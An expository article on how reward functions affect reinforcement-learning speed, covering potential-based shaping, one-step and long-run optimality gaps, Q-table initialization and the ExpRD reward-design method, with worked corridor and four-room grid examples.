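# How informative a reward function is: one-step and long-run optimality gaps, and the speed of learning

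## Rewards, values and what it means to learn quickly

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the learner, learns how to act by trial and error. Nobody tells it which action is right. Each time it acts, its surroundings change and it receives a number, the reward. Over many attempts, it shifts towards the actions that bring more reward in total. The reward function, usually written by a human designer, sets the reward for each action in each state. Engineers have applied reinforcement learning to robots, board games and, more recently, training language models.

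A designer can change a reward function in many ways without changing which behaviour is best. Multiplying every reward by ten is a simple example, and many others are less obvious. But two reward functions with the same best behaviour can differ greatly in how soon a learner finds it.

Sowerby, Zhou and Littman (2022), in *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning*, showed this on a small grid familiar from Russell and Norvig's AI textbook. The learner moves in four directions towards a goal and must avoid lava. Each move goes the intended way with probability 0.8 and slips to each side with probability 0.1. The researchers fixed a target behaviour, one direction for every square, and then generated reward functions by giving each square a random number between −1 and 1. Of about 10 million reward functions, about 5,000 made the target behaviour optimal. With each of these 5,000, they ran the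 same learning algorithm for 10,000 steps and counted the steps at which the learner's preferred action matched the target. The counts varied widely, and only the reward function can account for the spread, since the grid, the algorithm and the target never changed.

They counted matching actions rather than collected reward because a reward function with larger numbers everywhere would score higher on collected reward even if the agent learned no faster. The experiment used only one tiny grid, with rewards that no designer would write by hand, but it establishes that the optimal behaviour alone does not determine how quickly an agent learns. Sowerby and colleagues then related learning speed to how far the discount factor, defined below, can fall before the target behaviour stops being optimal.

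### States, policies and values

The standard model of such a problem is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities T(s′ | s, a) for landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s, a reward function R, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. A policy π is a rule for choosing an action in each state, possibly at random. Many tasks come in episodes. The learner starts in some state, acts until it reaches a terminal state, and then starts again.

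Rewards further off count for less. If the learner receives r₀ now, r₁ one step later and so on, its return is

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The discount factor keeps this sum finite when an episode never ends, and it favours reaching a goal sooner. In an example from the textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), with γ = 0.99, a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17. We can also interpret 1 − γ as the chance that the interaction ends at the next step, so γ = 0.9 gives a horizon of roughly ten steps. A learner with γ = 0 is myopic and considers only the immediate reward.

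The state value V(s) of a policy is the return it brings on average from state s. The action value Q(s, a) is the average return from taking action a first and following the policy afterwards:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ · (the average of V(s′) over the possible next states s′).

A star marks the values of the best possible policy. V⋆(s) is the largest return that any policy can achieve from s, and it equals the maximum of Q⋆(s, a) over actions a. Choosing the action with the highest Q is called acting greedily. A learner that knew Q⋆ exactly could follow an optimal policy by acting greedily in every state, without planning ahead, because Q⋆ already accounts for future rewards.

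For example, a learner starts in state 1 of a corridor with four states, numbered 1 to 4. It can move left or right, but moving left in state 1 leaves it where it is. Moving right from state 4 gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. Every other move gives a reward of 0, and γ is 0.9. The best policy is to always move right. Under this policy, state 4 has a value of 1 because the reward comes immediately. From state 3 the reward comes one step later, so the value is 0.9. The value is 0.9² = 0.81 in state 2 and 0.9³ = 0.729 in state 1. If the learner moves left once and then follows the best policy, the value of that move is 0.9 times the value of the state where it ends up.

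| State | V⋆ | Q⋆ of moving right | Q⋆ of moving left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.729 | 0.729 | 0.6561 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.6561 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.729 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0.81 |

### Two ways to learn

Q-learning, the algorithm in the grid experiment, keeps a table with an estimate of Q for every state and action. After each step it moves one entry towards what the learner has just seen:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α · [r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

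Here r is the reward received, the maximum is over the actions a′ available in the next state, and α is a step size between 0 and 1. The learner usually takes the action with the highest value in its current table and sometimes tries another.

The corridor is small enough to work through the algorithm by hand. Suppose the table starts at zero, α is 1, and the learner acts greedily, breaking ties by a coin toss. In the first episode every entry is zero, so the learner wanders at random until it leaves state 4 on the right, which takes 20 steps on average. Only the entry for moving right from state 4 changes, and it becomes 1. In the second episode the learner wanders again until it steps from state 3 to state 4, and the entry for moving right from state 3 becomes 0.9. The third episode updates the entry for moving right from state 2, and the fourth does the same for state 1. The nonzero entries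 thus extend back one state per episode. The four episodes take 20, 13, 8 and 5 steps on average, for a total of 46. After that, the learner walks straight out in 4 steps.

In their simplest form, policy-gradient methods don't use a table of values. The policy has adjustable parameters that set the probability of each action. After each episode, the learner adjusts the parameters slightly to make the actions it took more likely, in proportion to the return that followed them. Devidze (2024), in *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, points out that this works poorly when rewards are rare. Until the first non-zero reward arrives, the parameters don't change and the learner keeps acting at random. When a reward does come at the end of a long sequence, it is hard to tell which actions led to it. In the corridor, the first successful episode also makes its useless left moves more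 likely, and only averaging over many episodes corrects this.

How long a learner waits for its first reward depends on the environment as well as the reward function. With 20 states instead of 4, a random walk takes 420 steps on average to leave the corridor. If a move left always sends the learner back to state 1, the average rises to about 2.1 million steps, even though the reward function, the optimal policy and the shortest way out, 20 steps, are unchanged.

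That contrast helps reconcile two findings that look opposed. Devidze, Radanovic and colleagues, in *Explicable Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, recall that in the worst case learning slows exponentially with the length of the delay before a reward. Vastola and Rajan (2026), in *Spatial But Not Temporal Reward Sparsity Drives Slow Policy Learning*, solved a minimal model of a learner chasing a moving target and found that delay only added a fairly short phase in which the learner refined its path. Having few actions that earn a high reward could slow learning exponentially, but the slowdown became polynomial when the features of the environment varied a lot, because the easier situations then worked as a built-in curriculum. Both results can hold, because the model is deliberately simple and a worst case is not typical. The two long corridors have the same shortest delay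 and differ in how rarely random play reaches the reward.

### Three yardsticks of speed

"Fast" can mean several things, and researchers use three main measures.

Experimenters mostly count the episodes a learner needs to reach some level of performance. Randløv (1998), in *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?* ("How do you teach a computer to ride a bicycle?"), reported that 40 learners on a simulated bicycle, punished only for falling over, needed an average of about 500 falls each before they could stay upright for 1,000 seconds. In the corridor, the threshold might be 90% of the best possible return from state 1. The Q-learner above reaches it after three episodes. Its policy then still chooses between the two actions with equal probability in state 1 but goes right everywhere else, so its expected return is 0.663, compared with a best possible 0.729. The measure depends on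 the chosen threshold, and changing the threshold can reverse which of two reward functions appears to give faster learning.

Theorists measure learning speed by sample complexity, the number of steps or episodes after which the learner has, with probability at least 1 − δ, a policy whose value is within ε of the optimum. The designer or theorist chooses ε and δ. With ε = 0.1 the corridor learner again needs three episodes, since 0.663 is only 0.066 below the optimum of 0.729, and with ε = 0.05 it needs four. The average of 46 steps can't serve as a bound, because an unlucky learner can wander for much longer and the bound has to allow for that.

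Regret is the difference between the return of an optimal policy and the expected return of the policy the learner followed, summed over episodes. The corridor learner expects returns of 0.275, 0.386, 0.524 and 0.663 in its first four episodes, while an optimal policy would get 0.729 in each. Its total regret is therefore about 1.07, and it stops growing after the fourth episode.

The measures can conflict, because a learner that explores recklessly may find a good policy in few steps but accumulate a large regret on the way. That regret matters for a robot that breaks when it falls, but hardly at all in a simulator. Regret also depends on the scale of the rewards, so doubling every reward doubles the regret without changing how the learner learns. Comparing two reward functions fairly therefore requires a common standard outside both, such as the original task reward or, as in the grid experiment,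 agreement with a target policy.

### Changing the reward without changing the task

If many reward functions share an optimal policy, a designer can look for one that lets an agent learn that policy faster. A bonus for progress, the natural first idea, can fail badly.

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, wanted a simulated bicycle to balance and reach a particular place. In their first experiments, they rewarded the learner for riding towards the goal and did not punish it for riding away. The learner "drove in circles with a radius of 20–50 meters around the starting point" (quoted in Klassen, 2016, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*). On every lap, it received rewards while riding towards the goal and no punishment while riding back. The learning algorithm had found a good policy for its reward function, but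 that function no longer described the task.

The same trap can arise in the corridor. Suppose every move right earns a bonus of 0.3 and moves left earn nothing. A learner in state 4 can leave and collect 1.3, or it can step back to state 3, return to state 4 for the bonus, and repeat this forever, which is worth 0.9 × 0.3 / (1 − 0.81), or about 1.42. The best policy is therefore never to leave. With a bonus of 0.2, moving back and forth is worth only about 0.95, compared with 1.2 for leaving, and going right remains optimal everywhere. Nothing in the appearance of the reward function shows that such a small increase in the bonus would change the best policy.

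Hence the requirement of invariance: a redesigned reward must not make any behaviour optimal that was not optimal under the original. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a general way to meet it, potential-based shaping. The designer assigns each state a number Φ(s), its potential, and adds to the reward for every move from s to s′ the term

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

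Moving to a state of higher potential tends to earn a bonus, and moving back down costs something. To see why this leaves the optimal policies alone, add up the extra terms along any path s₀, s₁, s₂, …, sₙ, discounting each in the usual way:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)] + [γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂)] + … + [γⁿΦ(sₙ) − γⁿ⁻¹Φ(sₙ₋₁)]

The first part of each bracket cancels the second part of the next. The whole sum collapses, like a telescope, to γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀). As Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022), in *Calculus on MDPs*, set out, if the path runs on for ever, γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, then the first term shrinks to nothing. What remains is −Φ(s₀), and the learner has no influence over where it starts. Every policy's return shifts by the same amount, so their ranking cannot change, whatever the transition probabilities are. The same argument from any state gives

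Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s)

for the shaped action values Q′ of any policy. All actions in a state drop by the same Φ(s), so the greedy choice stays put. Klassen notes a useful consequence: near-optimal policies stay near-optimal too, which matters because learners seldom reach the exact optimum.

When episodes can end, the terminal state has to have a potential of zero. Otherwise the leftover term γⁿΦ(sₙ) depends on when, and whether, the learner finishes. If the corridor's exit had potential −2 and every other state 0, leaving would give a reward of 1 − 1.8 = −0.8, and a learner would get a higher return, 0, by staying inside forever.

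Ng and colleagues also proved the converse, that only added rewards of the potential form are safe whatever the transition probabilities are. Any other added reward changes the optimal policy in some environment. Jenner and colleagues reached the same conclusion while requiring safety across a much smaller set of environments. The bonus of 0.2 does not contradict this, since it is safe only in this corridor at this discount factor. A designer who knows the environment exactly can check such a bonus by calculation, but would often have little need of a learner.

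Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, separates two questions about a shaped reward: whether its solutions still solve the original task, and whether it is easier to learn from. Invariance settles only the first, which has firm answers under stated conditions. Theory on the second is more limited and tied to particular constructions. Potentials close to V⋆ help a great deal, but Parr (2024), in *Shaping*, warns that a terrible potential can slow convergence and waste exploration, even though it preserves the optimal policy.

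This can happen even with a reasonable choice of potential. Suppose each corridor state's potential is its number, 1 to 4, and the exit's is 0. Moving right from states 1, 2 and 3 now gives rewards of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, which seems like a sensible way to reward progress. But in state 4, moving right gives 1 − 4 = −3, while moving left gives 0.9 × 3 − 4 = −1.3. Moving right is still optimal there, with a long-run value of −3 against −3.19 for moving left. However, after its first exit, a Q-learner that starts from a table of zeros will keep moving left from state 4 until its estimate for that action falls below −3.

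## One-step, h-step and long-run optimality gaps

With the state numbers as potentials, the immediate reward in state 4 of the corridor was higher for moving left, although moving right was worth more in the long run. Optimality gaps measure this kind of disagreement. A gap is the reward a learner loses in a given state by taking another action instead of the optimal one, and its size depends on how many future rewards it includes.

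### Definitions, and a trap in the counting

Fix an optimal policy π. Devidze and colleagues, in their 2021 work on explicable rewards, write Q_h(s, a) for the average discounted sum of the immediate reward and the next h rewards when the learner takes action a in state s and follows π from then on:

Q_h(s, a) = the average of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … + γʰr_h

The h-step optimality gap of action a is

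δ_h(s, a) = Q_h(s, π(s)) − Q_h(s, a).

When h = 0, only the immediate reward counts, and the h-step gap is the one-step gap, δ₀(s, a) = R(s, π(s)) − R(s, a). As h goes to infinity, it becomes the long-run gap, δ∞(s, a) = V⋆(s) − Q⋆(s, a).

The long-run gap is zero for an optimal action and positive for any other. The one-step and h-step gaps can be negative, and they can depend on which optimal policy is used as π. Suppose γ is 0.9 and two actions are equally good: the first gives a reward of 0.9 immediately, and the second gives 0 immediately and 1 a step later. A third action gives 0.5 immediately and nothing afterwards. Its long-run gap is 0.4 whichever optimal action π takes, but its one-step gap is 0.4 if π takes the first action and −0.5 if π takes the second.

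The step counts differ between the original papers. *Informativeness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning* (Devidze, Kamalaruban and Singla, 2024) prints the same sum, from step 0 to step h, but its "h = 1" case includes only the immediate reward. Its h = 1 therefore corresponds to h = 0 in the definitions above and in the 2021 paper.

### The gaps in the corridor

In the corridor, moving left is always the wrong action. The values already worked out give long-run gaps of 0.729 − 0.6561 = 0.0729 in state 1 and 0.1539, 0.171 and 0.19 in states 2 to 4. The one-step gaps are 0, 0, 0 and 1, because only moving right from state 4 earns a reward. The table shows the h-step gaps for horizons in between.

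| State | h = 0 | h = 1 | h = 2 | h = 3 | h = 4 and above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.729 | 0.0729 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.1539 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.171 | 0.171 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.19 |

In state 1, a learner that goes right reaches the reward on its fourth move, and a learner that first bumps into the wall on the left reaches it on its fifth. Neither has earned anything up to h = 2, so the gap is 0. At h = 3 the first learner has earned 0.729 and the second nothing, so moving left seems to forfeit the whole reward, although it only delays it by one step. At h = 4 the second learner has earned 0.6561, and the gap falls to 0.0729, a tenth of its previous value. The gap therefore need not grow steadily with h.

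The sign of a gap shows whether the rewards counted so far favour the right action, and a learner that compares exact values needs only the sign. In state 1 the sign is correct from h = 3 onwards, although the size is still far off at h = 3. The size matters when estimates are noisy or slightly wrong, because a small error can reverse the sign of a small gap. The size also depends on the units of reward, so doubling every reward doubles every gap without changing any sign.

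Counting more rewards can also push the gap further in the wrong direction before correcting it. With the state numbers as potentials, the one-step gap of left in state 4 is −3 − (−1.3) = −1.7. Counting one more reward makes it −2.24, because a learner that steps back to state 3 then collects 0.6 for returning to state 4. The gap reaches its long-run value of 0.19 only at h = 2, when that learner has also received the −3 reward for leaving.

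### Shaping with the optimal value function

One choice of potential removes the dependence on h altogether. Set Φ(s) = V⋆(s), with 0 for terminal states. The shaped reward for taking action a in state s is then, on average over the next states,

R(s, a) + γ · (the average of V⋆(s′)) − V⋆(s).

The first two terms sum to Q⋆(s, a) by definition, so the shaped reward is Q⋆(s, a) − V⋆(s). This is 0 for an optimal action and negative for any other action, where it equals minus the long-run gap. The one-step gap of the shaped reward is therefore the long-run gap of the original task.

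The same holds for every larger h. After the first action the learner follows π, which only takes optimal actions, and each of those earns 0 on average, so counting more rewards adds 0 on average. Devidze gives this argument as a proof by induction on h. The cancelling sum behind potential-based shaping leads to the same result. Over the immediate reward and the next h, the potentials cancel except for −V⋆(s) at the start and γʰ⁺¹V⋆ of the state reached at the end. The second term is the value of all the rewards left out of the count.

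In the corridor, every rightward move now earns 0, including the move out of state 4, where the reward of 1 cancels the potential of 1. Leftward moves earn −0.0729, −0.1539, −0.171 and −0.19, so even a myopic learner would choose correctly in every state.

The earlier Q-learner, which starts from a table of zeros and acts greedily, also does much better. The first time it moves left from a state, the entry for that move becomes negative while the entry for moving right stays at 0, so it makes each mistake at most once. A wrong move adds one extra step in state 1 and two in each of the other states, so mistakes add at most 7 steps in total. Under the original reward, the learner took an average total of 46 steps over its four learning episodes, 30 more than four direct walks would need.

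Exact zeros require a deterministic environment. On the slippery grid with lava, the agent can choose an optimal move but slip towards a worse square and earn a negative reward, or choose a suboptimal move but slip to a better square and earn a positive one. The average rewards still rank the actions correctly, but the learner has to sample each action several times to estimate these averages.

One drawback of this shaping is that the designer must know V⋆, and anyone who knows V⋆ and how the environment works can already work out the optimal policy. The shaped reward is also dense, which makes it harder for a person to read. In the corridor, it is non-zero in all four states, while the original reward is non-zero in only one. Devidze and colleagues built a criterion from these gaps partly to balance informativeness against readability.

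In practice designers estimate V⋆. Klassen reports that Ng and colleagues, for a grid where every step costs 1 and a move succeeds with probability 0.8, used minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8. Canonaco, Ardon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, instead solve a coarse version of the task, such as one that treats each room of a building as a single state, and use its optimal values as potentials. If every potential is within e of V⋆, the one-step gap is within 2γe of the long-run gap, so its sign is correct wherever the long-run gap is larger than 2γe. In the corridor, the sign stays correct in every state if no potential is off by more than 0.04.

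### Starting values can do the same work

A perfect potential does not guarantee fast learning. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, shaped the reward on a 25 × 25 grid with the exact V⋆ and varied only the initial value of the Q-table entries. The learner did not converge within 100,000 training steps when every entry started at 1 or −1. When every entry started at 0, it converged fast but took many more steps to settle, because it could not distinguish an optimal action that earned 0 from an action it had not yet tried. Starting with slightly pessimistic values, 0.01 away from zero, fixed this problem.

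The first update explains this. If every entry starts at the same number q, trying an action raises its entry when the shaped reward is above (1 − γ)q and lowers it when the reward is below. A gap compares two actions, but a learner that has tried only one of them compares its reward with this threshold. In the corridor, with V⋆ as the potential, any q between −0.729 and 0 makes the first move right raise its entry and the first move left lower it. With q = −1 the threshold is −0.1, so bumping into the wall in state 1, which earns −0.0729, raises that action's entry. A greedy learner that happens to try it first will repeat it until a random exploratory move makes it try another action. With q = 1, correct and incorrect moves both lower their entries, and the learner has to try each action repeatedly to tell them apart.

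An older result closely connects rewards and starting values. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, compared two Q-learners. One receives rewards shaped with a potential Φ and starts from a table Q₀(s, a). The other receives the original rewards and starts from Q₀(s, a) + Φ(s). If both go through the same experiences, the second table stays exactly Φ(s) above the first.

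To see why, suppose that this holds before some step from s to s′ with original reward r. The first learner corrects its entry by α times

r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a),

where Q is its own table. The second learner's table holds Q + Φ, so it corrects by α times

r + γ · max [Q(s′, a′) + Φ(s′)] − [Q(s, a) + Φ(s)].

Φ(s′) is the same for every action a′, so it can be taken outside the maximum, and the two corrections are equal. Both entries therefore change by the same amount, and the difference between the tables stays the same.

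The two learners also choose each action with the same probability under most rules for choosing actions. These rules depend only on the differences between entries, and within a state the two tables differ by the same constant for every action. Wiewiora lists the greedy rule, the greedy rule with occasional random moves, and the soft-max rule, which prefers higher entries without always taking the highest. The proof covers Q-learning, and Wiewiora states that it extends to related methods that learn values from one step to the next.

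In the corridor, the second learner starts with both entries at 0.729 for state 1, 0.81 for state 2, 0.9 for state 3 and 1 for state 4. If it moves left from state 4, it receives no reward and arrives in a state worth 0.9, so with α = 1 the entry drops from 1 to 0.81. This drop of 0.19 is the penalty the shaped reward would have imposed. Using the state numbers as potentials causes trouble because it amounts to starting with an entry of 4 for leaving state 4, a move worth only 1. After the first exit, that entry falls below the one for moving left.

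So the information in a shaped reward comes from the designer. The learner could compute every bonus γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) itself from a list of potentials, and shaping gives it no extra observations of the environment. The 20-state corridor in which every move left leads back to state 1 shows how much such a list can help. Starting from a table of zeros with the original reward, the learner needs about 2.1 million steps on average to leave the corridor once. If it starts from V⋆ instead, it tries moving left at most once in each state, which adds at most 1 + 2 + … + 20 = 210 steps, and it leaves within 230. The reward function is the same in both cases, and its one-step gap is 0 in 19 of the 20 states.

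This limits what a reward function's gaps can predict. Two learners can make the same progress at every step on reward functions with very different one-step gaps if their starting tables compensate for the difference. Gaps can rank reward functions by learning speed only if the learners start from the same table.

Wiewiora recommends initializing a tabular learner's table with the potential instead of changing the rewards. Shaping may still be useful when states are continuous and the learner has to approximate values. Müller and Kudenko make a similar point about deep reinforcement learning, where a neural network replaces the table and starting values are hard to set.

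Earlier research on goal-directed tasks showed that starting values below the true ones can make the search for a goal take time exponential in the number of states and actions, while optimistic values keep it polynomial if the environment is deterministic. Because of the equivalence, a potential that is too low can cause the same delay. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) cites a related condition for R-max, an algorithm that learns a model of the environment and treats unfamiliar actions as highly valuable. Shaping preserves this optimism when Φ(s) is at least V⋆(s) in every state.

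For simple policy-gradient learners, which use full returns and have no table to fill, Canonaco and colleagues prove that shaping amounts to subtracting a baseline, a number that depends only on the state, from the return that follows each action. This leaves the average update unchanged, and a good baseline, such as V⋆, makes individual updates less noisy. Learners that look only a few steps ahead benefit more, because shaping with V⋆ lets them choose correctly from immediate rewards alone.

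### When episodes end or run out of time

All of this relies on potentials that cancel, and an episode that stops in state s_N after N steps leaves the term γᴺΦ(s_N) over.

Grześ illustrates the problem with two terminal states. Entering the first gives a reward of 0 and entering the second gives 100, so the second is the better goal. The designer, however, gives the first a potential of 1,000 and the second a potential of 10. From a neighbouring state with potential 0, the shaped rewards are 1,000γ and 100 + 10γ, so the learner prefers the wrong goal whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1. An earlier proposal was to give no shaping reward on the last step. This also fails, because the states just before the two goals can have potentials of 1,000 and 10 themselves. Only the rule already given, a potential of zero at terminal states, fixes both cases.

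This requirement also complicates a remedy that Müller and Kudenko propose for badly chosen starting values. They add a constant to the potential of every non-terminal state, which has the same effect as adding it to every entry in the starting table. Terminal states must keep a potential of 0, so the whole shift appears in the last step. In the corridor with V⋆ as the potential, adding c to all four states leaves the one-step gaps in states 1 to 3 unchanged but changes the gap in state 4 from 0.19 to 0.19 − 0.9c. Once c exceeds about 0.21, turning back in state 4 earns a higher immediate reward than exiting. Müller and Kudenko therefore warn that the method is less suitable where episodes are short or where it matters which terminal state the learner reaches.

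Time limits are harder to handle. Experimenters often stop an episode after a fixed number of steps. Grześ treats the state where this happens as terminal for that episode, so its potential must be zero, although the same state keeps its usual potential whenever the learner merely passes through. This rule preserves the ranking of policies over the limited time but can make the immediate reward less informative. Suppose the corridor has a limit of four steps and the learner spends its first move bumping into the wall. Its fourth move takes it right from state 3 to state 4, where time runs out. With V⋆ as the potential, that optimal move earns 0 + 0 − 0.9 = −0.9. A move left would earn the same, so the one-step gap is zero.

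The right treatment depends on whether the time limit is part of the task. If it is, the values should depend on the time remaining, and a potential computed from them is already zero when time runs out. If the limit is only a convenience, an exact V⋆ can keep its usual value at the cut-off. The shaped reward then still averages 0 for optimal actions and less than 0 for others, so no policy can beat the optimal one, however early the episode stops.

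Estimated potentials lack this protection, so a learner may come to prefer ending in a high-potential state when time runs out. Canonaco and colleagues prove that, in tasks with a goal, shaping still preserves the ranking among all policies that reach the goal within the time limit. The theorem doesn't cover policies that miss the goal, and shaping can rank one of these above a policy that reaches it. If state 3 of the corridor has a potential of 2 and the limit is four steps, a learner that shuttles between states 2 and 3 ends in state 3 with a leftover of 0.9⁴ × 2, or about 1.31, which is more than the 0.729 for leaving.

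For tasks in general, they prove that the optimal policy remains optimal if the limit H is greater than

log_γ [(value of the best policy − value of the second-best) / (Φ_max + R_max / (1 − γ))],

where Φ_max is the largest potential and R_max the largest reward. In the corridor, any fixed rule other than always moving right never gets out, so the difference in the numerator is 0.729. With potentials of at most 1, the formula asks for a limit of 26 steps. A direct calculation shows that 4 are enough, since a learner that stays inside gets a leftover of at most 0.9⁴, or about 0.656.

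They also tested the effect on a map of eight rooms, using potentials from a version of the task that kept only the rooms and their connections. Q-learning with these potentials and no correction for the time limit did better than an earlier method that trains a second learner to avoid the bias.

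## A criterion built from the gaps, and its trade-off with sparse rewards

Devidze and colleagues looked for a compromise between the dense V⋆-shaped reward and one that a person can easily read. They intended it for teachers rewarding people in educational games and training simulators, for engineers specifying robot tasks through subgoals, and for checking rewards for tampering, which is easier when the list is short. Their 2021 framework, ExpRD, scores informativeness with the h-step gaps and limits the number of states in which any action earns a non-zero reward.

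That number is an untested stand-in for readability. Devidze proposes future work comparing how people learn under different kinds of reward, for example in surgical simulators.

### The score

The designer picks a set of target policies, all optimal in the original task, and a set of horizons H. The score of a reward function R is

I(R) = the sum of ℓ(δ_h(s, a)) over all target policies, horizons h in H, states s and suboptimal actions a.

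The gap δ_h(s, a) is the h-step gap defined earlier, computed with R and the target policy in question. "Suboptimal" means suboptimal under the original reward. The function ℓ never decreases and is concave, so raising a small or negative gap adds at least as much to the score as raising a large gap by the same amount.

In their main example, ℓ is the negated hinge loss:

ℓ = −max(0, long-run gap of the original reward − δ_h(s, a)).

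It subtracts only the shortfall. Once the h-step gap reaches the original long-run gap, the term is 0, and a wider gap earns nothing extra. The corridor's original reward has these shortfalls for moving left:

| State | Original long-run gap | Shortfall at h = 0 | Shortfall at h = 1 | Shortfall at h = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0729 | 0.0729 | 0.0729 | 0.0729 |
| 2 | 0.1539 | 0.1539 | 0.1539 | 0 |
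| 3 | 0.171 | 0.171 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.19 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 0.5878 | 0.3978 | 0.2268 | 0.0729 |

With H = {0, 1} the score is −(0.3978 + 0.2268) = −0.6246. Shaping with V⋆ scores 0, because it makes every h-step gap equal to the original long-run gap. No reward function can score higher, since no term in the score is positive.

The score depends heavily on which horizons the designer includes. The original reward has no shortfall in any state when h ≥ 3. A designer who used only those horizons would give it the same perfect score as the V⋆-shaped reward, although the Q-learner needs at least twice as many steps with the original.

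### Designing a reward on a budget

ExpRD starts from a task whose original reward is non-zero only in goal states. The designer may put rewards in those states and in at most B others, and no reward may exceed R_max in absolute value. Among the reward functions that meet these limits and an invariance constraint, ExpRD looks for the one with the highest score. The invariance constraint requires that, in every state, the long-run value of the target policy's action exceed that of each suboptimal action by at least the smallest long-run gap the state had under the original reward.

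Devidze and colleagues state that any policy optimal under the new reward is then optimal under the original one. This is true if the task has only one optimal policy or the target set contains all of them, but it can fail if the set leaves some out. Suppose γ is 0.9 and a learner can either end the episode at once for a reward of 1 or move to a second state, where actions b and c both end it for 1. Ending at once is better, with a return of 1 rather than 0.9. If the only target policy takes b in the second state, the constraint compares ending at once with moving on and taking b. It does not cover c, so the designer could raise the reward for c to 5 if R_max allows it. The best policy would then be to move on and take c, for a return of 4.5.

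Once the designer has settled which states may carry rewards, finding the best rewards is a routine calculation. The target policy and the transition probabilities are fixed, so every gap is a weighted sum of rewards with known weights. In the corridor, for instance, the gap of moving left from state 3 at h = 1 is

R(3, right) + 0.9 · R(4, right) − R(3, left) − 0.9 · R(2, right).

The score is concave in the rewards because it is a sum of concave functions, each applied to a weighted sum of the rewards. Because the constraints are also linear, every local maximum is a global maximum, and standard solvers can find one. A solution always exists because the original reward meets every constraint.

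Choosing the states is harder because the number of possible sets grows very quickly, so ExpRD chooses them greedily. It starts with only the goal states, solves the concave problem with each remaining state added in turn, and keeps the state that raises the score most. It repeats this until the budget runs out. A designer with prior knowledge can also add a term, weighted by λ, that favours states believed to be important. The choice depends only on the score when λ = 0, and only on the prior knowledge when λ is very large.

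In the corridor, take H = {0, 1}, R_max = 1 and a budget of one state besides state 4. Adding state 1 raises the best possible score from −0.6246 to −0.3249. Adding state 2 instead raises it to −0.3168, and adding state 3 raises it to −0.2997, so the greedy algorithm picks state 3. One reward function that reaches this score gives 0.171 for moving right from state 3, −0.1539 for moving left from state 4, 1 for leaving and 0 for everything else. Stepping back from state 4 and returning earns zero discounted reward in total, because −0.1539 + 0.9 × 0.171 = 0. With this reward function, the Q-learner from the earlier sections, starting from a table of zeros, needs 32 steps on average over its first four episodes, compared with 46 for the original reward and 23 or fewer for the dense one.

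Devidze and colleagues prove that the greedy choice cannot be too bad. They subtract a small penalty for large rewards from the score and compare the gain over using goal states alone. The greedy gain is at least 1 − e^(−c) times the best possible gain for the same budget, where

c = κ · (m / M) · d₁² / (d₀² + d₁²).

Here m and M are the smallest and largest curvature of the penalized score, d₁ is a lower bound on its slope in the directions of unused states, and d₀ is an upper bound on the slope that remains in the states already in use. The term κ, which is at most 1, reflects how much room the constraints leave for changing the rewards. (The original paper writes γ for c, but this γ is not the discount factor.) Since c is below 1, the guarantee is below 63%, and with c = 0.1 it is under 10%. The proof also requires a smooth score, but the hinge loss used in the experiments has a kink where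 the shortfall reaches zero, so the theorem does not strictly apply to it.

### Four rooms

The main experiment used a 7 × 7 grid of 49 states, divided into four rooms, with a goal in the top-right corner. The original reward was 10 for moving right from the goal square, which ended the episode, and 0 for everything else. One move in ten was replaced by a random other move, and γ was 0.95. The researchers trained a Q-learner on each reward function in episodes of at most 50 steps and measured its performance by the original reward, averaged over 40 runs. ExpRD used a single target policy and the horizons 1, 4, 8, 16 and 32.

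For comparison, the researchers designed a reward by hand. They gave scores to the squares they thought important, chiefly the four doorways, and picked the top five besides the goal. In each of these, an optimal move earned 1 and any other move cost 1. They also tried ExpRD on the same five squares, and used the values of the hand-made reward as a potential for shaping. Devidze reports the number of episodes the learner needed to reach 25%, 75% and 95% of the total expected reward:

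| Reward function | States with rewards | Score | 25% | 75% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | −0.1557 | 1,688 | 6,752 | 20,570 |
| Hand-made | 6 | −0.1122 | 1,010 | never | never |
| ExpRD, hand-picked squares | 6 | −0.1070 | 49 | 773 | 14,252 |
| ExpRD, budget of 3 | 4 | −0.0842 | 177 | 474 | 1,514 |
| Shaping with hand-made values | 49 | −0.0797 | 35 | 79 | 146 |
| ExpRD, budget of 5 | 6 | −0.0709 | 37 | 280 | 822 |
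| ExpRD, no limit | 49 | 0 | 9 | 48 | 90 |
| Shaping with V⋆ | 49 | 0 | 3 | 5 | 15 |

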